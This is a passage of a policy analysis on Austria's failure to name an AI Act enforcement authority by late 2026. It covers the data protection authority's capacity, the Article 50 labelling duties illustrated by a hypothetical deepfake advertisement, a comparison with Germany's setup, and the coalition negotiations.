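The DSB already has the independence that the other candidates would need. Matthias Schmidl has run it since January 2024, and no minister can give him instructions. It can prohibit unlawful data processing and impose fines, and the Federal Administrative Court reviews its decisions. Under the fourth model, it would supervise AI beyond the areas covered by Article 74(8), either alone or as the main authority.

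The DSB considers the matter settled for those areas. In its first newsletter of 2026, Schmidl wrote that under Article 74(8) Austria must "in any case" name the DSB as the sectoral authority for certain high-risk systems, and that parliament was free to give it others (Datenschutzbehörde, 2026). Hamburg's commissioner had made much the same claim for German data protection authorities in July 2025.

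The wording also allows another authority that meets the same conditions. The Datenschutzbehörde describes this more accurately in its annual report, adding in brackets that a body with the same complete independence would also qualify. The difference may not matter much in practice, because Austria would otherwise have to create or convert a second authority with the same guarantees just for these areas.

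Under Article 43(1), the market surveillance authority also acts as the certifying organisation for biometric systems intended for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. In that role, the DSB would have to assess facial recognition software for the police before its first use and supervise it afterwards. Schmidl also told his audience at the Chamber of Labour that the DSB might become responsible for the Act's bans.

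Schmidl calls this a paradigm shift for the DSB, because market surveillance deals with products and can end with an order to take them off the market, whereas the DSB has so far protected a fundamental right. He is right about the subject matter. The DSB usually examines how a particular company or public body has handled personal data, as in the case of the credit agency, while a market surveillance authority examines whether a product meets technical requirements, wherever customers use it. Procedure would change less, since the DSB has long experience of investigating companies, giving them orders and defending its decisions in court.

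One of the DSB's five departments handles data protection cases involving AI and is preparing the authority for the AI Act. DSB staff take part in working groups on bans, high-risk systems, law enforcement and other topics at the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate. The DSB and the AI Service Desk have divided up their advice so that only the DSB explains how the Act relates to data protection law. The DSB agreed its published answers with the desk.

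### Staff and cases at the DSB

At the end of 2025 the DSB had 58 staff, including five trainees and four agency workers. Its budget rose from EUR 5.7 million in 2024 to EUR 6.1 million in 2025 and was due to fall to EUR 5.9 million in 2026. The DSB's *Newsletter Nr. 2/2025* (2025) describes this as a real-terms cut by 2026 at the latest, because costs had risen. The number of regular posts stayed at 51 full-time equivalents, but from July 2025 the DSB could no longer replace most of the about 20 trainees it had that year.

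At the same time, the number of complaints rose sharply, as the figures in the annual report show:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic complaints received | 2,389 | 3,019 | 5,300 |
| Domestic complaints closed | 1,978 | 2,397 | 3,403 |
| Cross-border complaints received in Austria | 433 | 600 | 1,364 |
| Data breaches reported | 1,142 | 1,319 | 1,855 |
| Investigations opened on the DSB's own initiative | 765 | 646 | 225 |

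The DSB closed 42% more domestic complaints in 2025 than in 2024, but the number it received rose by 76% and exceeded the number it closed by almost 1,900. Some of the extra work comes from AI. The DSB reports that many people now evidently write their complaints with chatbots, and that these complaints tend to be long and full of legal references. Complaints to the Federal Administrative Court about the DSB's delays almost doubled, from 56 to 108.

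Of these figures, the fall in own-initiative investigations matters most for the AI Act. The DSB attributes it to a new screening system, under which staff sort tips from the public before opening a case. In 2025 they screened about 1,800 submissions, took no action on 1,020 and answered 335 with a letter explaining the law. But the DSB has also decided to investigate on its own initiative only when it has a concrete suspicion of a serious breach. It gives priority to complaints because data protection law entitles complainants to a decision.

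Market surveillance depends heavily on own-initiative work. An authority has to select products, request documents and run tests, often before anyone has complained. Article 85 of the AI Act does not guarantee complainants a ruling. If the DSB took on AI supervision with its present staff and priorities, that work would be among the first to be neglected.

Schmidl has warned that the DSB cannot take on the AI Act without more people. It particularly needs staff with technical training. The DSB also has new duties under the new freedom of information law and the political advertising regulation, and the EU directive on platform work will bring more. When Schmidl appeared before the National Council's justice committee in September 2025, members of all parties praised the DSB's work. In the spring of 2026 he reported that budget negotiations were under way and that new posts would be difficult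 to obtain while the government was saving money. Naming the DSB could satisfy Article 74(8), but Article 70 also requires Austria to give its authorities enough qualified staff.

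## Rules in force without an Austrian enforcer, August to December 2026

On 2 August 2026 the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply, a year after Austria should have named the authorities to enforce them. The day before, State Secretary Pröll welcomed the rules in a Bundeskanzleramt press release, *Pröll* (2026). The release refers companies to the AI Service Desk for information but does not mention that Austria has no authority in place to check whether they comply.

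### What companies have to disclose

Article 50 contains four duties. Treitl and Schreiber (2026), who presented them for the AI Service Desk in July, assign the first two to providers and the other two to deployers.

- Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, for example with metadata or a watermark.
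- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features must inform the people concerned.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated texts that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest.

The rules do not require a label every time somebody uses AI. A newspaper may print an AI-generated article without a label if a journalist has reviewed it and the publisher takes editorial responsibility. An obviously satirical deepfake needs only a notice that does not spoil the work.

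Advertising is harder to judge. RTR explains that a deepfake can show a place or an event as well as a person, as long as it resembles something real and may falsely appear authentic. An AI image that adds a pool to an existing hotel would probably count, while a cartoon of the hotel would not. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the European Commission took the view in draft guidelines of May 2026 that companies must label deepfakes even if they do not intend to deceive anyone. The Commission published its final guidelines in July. Neither these nor the voluntary code of practice is binding, and Austrian companies have no national authority to ask for a decision.

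The Chancellery has developed its own label for AI in the federal administration and first used it for "ida", a chatbot that answers questions about digital public services. The label has four categories, based on how independently a system acts and how its results can affect people. The Chancellery also plans an independent office to advise ministries on using the label.

This goes further than Article 50 requires, but advice from such an office would not replace supervision. In October Grüne (2026) criticised the government for introducing GovGPT and AI in the federal electronic filing system without an independent check. epicenter.works objected to the planned rules on automated official decisions for a similar reason: the authority using the AI would carry out the spot checks itself.

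### A complaint about an unlabelled deepfake

Suppose an Austrian company that sells food supplements uses an AI video generator to make an advertisement. The video shows a well-known Viennese doctor recommending the product, though she has never done so. The company posts it on a social network without labelling it as AI-generated.

The company is a deployer because it uses the generator for its business. Januschewsky points out that even a one-person business with an image generator is a deployer. As a deployer, the company has to disclose that the video is artificial, at the latest when people first see it. The company that provides the generator has a separate duty to mark the file in a machine-readable way.

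A private person who made the same video as a joke would not have to label it, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Somebody who only shares the video is probably not a deployer either, since they did not use the AI system. The human rights organisation SOS Mitmensch (2026) wrote that distributing deepfakes without sufficient labelling had been illegal since August. That is broadly true of companies, political parties and associations that make deepfakes, but Article 50 does not cover everything that private accounts post.

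Anyone with reason to believe that the company broke the rules, not only the doctor, can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. In early October 2026, SOS Mitmensch tried to make such a complaint about deepfakes. The AI Service Desk replied that Austria was late in implementing the Act and had no complaints office. SOS Mitmensch's spokesman, Alexander Pollak, said this came as a surprise. The desk's answer was correct, and the SPÖ's Sascha Obrecht had predicted it in 2024.

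With an authority in place, the case could continue as follows:

1. The authority examines whether the video is a deepfake and asks the company how it made it.
2. It orders the company to add a label or take the video down.
3. It, or a court, imposes a fine, depending on the national law. For a small company with a turnover of EUR 2 million, the limit would be EUR 60,000.

Austria has no authority to take the first step and lacks the penalty rules for the third. If parliament passes those rules in 2027, the new authority could still order the company to label a video that is online at that time. But it probably couldn't fine the company for the autumn of 2026, because Austrian law punishes an administrative offence only if a penalty for it existed beforehand, and Article 99 leaves those penalties to national law. Companies that ignore Article 50 during the gap may therefore never be fined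 for it.

### Data protection, platforms and civil courts

The doctor can also complain to the DSB that the company used her face and voice without a legal basis. The DSB would examine the use of her data but not the missing label. It can fine the company and order it to delete the video, although the DSB already has a large backlog of complaints.

Data protection law can also apply to some private users whom Article 50 does not cover. It also exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice does not apply that exemption when somebody publishes personal data to an unlimited audience on the internet.

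Under the Digital Services Act, anyone can report the video to the platform as illegal content. The platform must examine the report and tell the person its decision. Illegal content includes material that breaches EU law, so a missing label could be enough, but the platform would have to find out whether the person who posted the video was acting professionally. It can more easily see that the video violates the doctor's rights. If the platform does not deal with reports properly, users can complain to KommAustria, which forwards the complaint if the platform is based in another member state. Reports and complaints can get the video removed, but they do not lead to a fine for the company that made it.

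The doctor can also sue the company to stop it from using her image and, in some cases, for damages. Competitors and consumer associations can take action against misleading advertising. The AI Act is also on the EU's list of laws that qualified consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, so a court could rule on a breach of Article 50 before Austria has an authority. But lawsuits cost money, and the claimant has to find evidence that an authority could demand. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which RTR mentions in its advice to people affected by AI. The directive would have made it easier to obtain such evidence for high-risk systems.

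Pollak's criticism that nobody can enforce the new rules is therefore right about the market surveillance authority's orders and fines, but victims still have some legal protection. Enforcement is weakest when a deepfake harms no identifiable person. If an association published a fake video of a riot in Vienna in which nobody was recognisable, the DSB would have no case and no individual could claim that their image rights were violated. The platform might remove the video, and prosecutors could act if it amounted to incitement to hatred. Otherwise, the main breach would be the missing label, which no Austrian authority could pursue.

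### What Germany has set up

Germany missed the same deadline but had a market surveillance authority in place four days before Article 50 took effect. The Bundestag adopted the implementing law on 11 June 2026, and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, approved it on 10 July. The law entered into force on 29 July, and Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that day that it was now the market surveillance authority, single point of contact and central complaints office.

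If the supplement company were based in Munich, the doctor or SOS Mitmensch could send the complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur, which would handle it or pass it on to the responsible authority. Complainants do not need to know how Germany has divided up the work. The division is complicated, as Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) shows.

| Task | Germany | Austria on 5 December 2026 |
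|---|---|---|
| Advice | AI Service Desk at the Bundesnetzagentur | AI Service Desk at the RTR |
| Complaints under the AI Act | Bundesnetzagentur | No office |
| AI without a specialised supervisor | Bundesnetzagentur | No authority |
| AI in financial services | Financial supervisor BaFin | Financial supervisor by default, no implementing law |
| High-risk AI in law enforcement, border management, justice and democracy | Independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | Undecided |
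| National rules on fines | In force | None |

The German authorities can inspect premises and, where appropriate, access AI systems remotely. Besides the large fines in the AI Act, the German statute provides for fines of up to EUR 50,000 for some other breaches, such as failing to keep certain technical documents. It does not allow fines against public bodies. Simmons & Simmons consider this exemption questionable under Article 99 of the AI Act.

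Germany created an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise the areas covered by Article 74(8), instead of giving them to the data protection authorities. Austria could do the same at the RTR. The Austrian government left this possibility open when it wrote, in a reply published by the Österreichisches Parlament, that the DSB or an equivalent authority should supervise these areas.

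But the German solution carries a legal risk. Article 74(8) refers to an authority "designated" under the EU's police data protection directive, which can be read to mean that the authority must already exist. Other language versions of the Act are more open, so a new body may be allowed. Critics also doubt whether the chamber's budget and the rules on its members' qualifications make it independent enough. If a court agreed with them, companies and public bodies could challenge the chamber's decisions. Austria would avoid this risk by naming the DSB.

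Germany has not solved the problem of overlapping responsibilities either. A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur helps the authorities interpret the Act consistently, but the statute has no binding procedure for settling disputes between them.

### The negotiations since the summer

The Greens want Austria to build on the RTR. In a press release of 30 July, the party's Süleyman Zorba argued that the government only had to give the RTR's existing AI Service Desk powers and resources. The Greens demanded a bill before the autumn.

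No bill came, and on 14 September Chancellor Christian Stocker (ÖVP) instead asked Pröll to write an AI strategy to replace the one from 2021. Grüne replied that the government was thinking about a strategy while people affected by manipulative AI still had nowhere to complain. In October, when Stocker proposed a United Nations AI centre in Vienna, Zorba called for parliament to establish an independent authority by the end of the year, with enough staff and money.

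By then the government had drafted at least part of an implementing law. Pröll's office told SOS Mitmensch that the draft was "in political coordination", meaning that the governing parties were discussing it. The office would not give a date because of these talks. This was some progress since March, but the public could not see which authority the draft named.

SOS Mitmensch published this answer on 19 November, hours before Pröll presented his AI agenda at the National Library in Vienna. He proposed adding to the constitution the principle that technological progress must serve people. News.at's *Pröll will Umgang mit KI in die Verfassung schreiben* (2026) also reported his plans for a European community for computing power and small data centres that run on renewable energy.

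None of the 15 fields of action in the Bundeskanzleramt's *KI-Agenda* (2026) covers supervising AI under the Act. Januschewsky criticised the agenda for leaving out the authority, the one AI task that Austria has to carry out itself. The agenda is a discussion draft and the implementing law is a separate project, so the omission does not mean that the government had dropped its plan for the authority. But the agenda will not speed up the law, since the strategy is not due until the first half of 2027.

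Two days later, on 21 November, Pröll said in a radio interview that he was confident a complaints office would be in place by the end of the year. People would be able to complain there about missing AI labels, for example. According to News.at's *Pröll* (2026), he described the negotiations with the coalition partners as intensive and in their final stages.

Pröll said the delay arose because the parties had disagreed about the basic structure. He wanted to avoid duplication and "hundreds of authorities" that would argue over who was responsible. This is a real problem, since AI affects almost every sector, but it does not explain why Austria needed over a year longer than the Act allowed. Germany, which has many more authorities to coordinate, has passed its law.

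The governing parties have not all made their positions equally clear:

- **ÖVP:** Pröll wants to fit the authority into the existing system without duplication. He has not publicly named an institution.
- **NEOS:** Their digital spokeswoman, Ines Holzegger, welcomed the progress and called for a modern digital authority that combines the main digital responsibilities in a one-stop shop. This resembles the single authority that Forgó and colleagues proposed in 2023.
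- **SPÖ:** The party has apparently not said in public which model it prefers.

The opposition FPÖ attacked the agenda for a different reason. Its leader, Herbert Kickl, accused Pröll of using AI to write it, according to Heute's *Kickl wirft ihm KI-Einsatz vor* (2026). The claim that AI wrote most of the text rests on an AI detector, so Januschewsky considers it unreliable. Even if the claim were true, Article 50 would not require a label if somebody had reviewed the text and the Chancellery took editorial responsibility for it. Kickl's criticism does not show whether the FPÖ wants an AI authority or which one it would choose.

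Pröll's timetable left less than six weeks. In 2023 and 2024, even the short law on the AI Service Desk took two months from submission to the debate in the upper house, even though it skipped a public consultation on a ministerial draft. An implementing law would be longer. The government could open a contact point for complaints sooner, but without a statute that office could do little more than collect them. By 5 December 2026, no draft law or decision on the authority had become public.

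The European Commission can bring an infringement procedure against a member state that misses such a deadline. It first sends a formal letter and can then take the case to the Court of Justice. When a country fails to report how it has written a directive into national law, the Court can impose a financial penalty in its first judgment. The AI Act is a regulation, so before the Court could impose a penalty, the Commission would have to win one case and then bring a second if Austria still did not comply.
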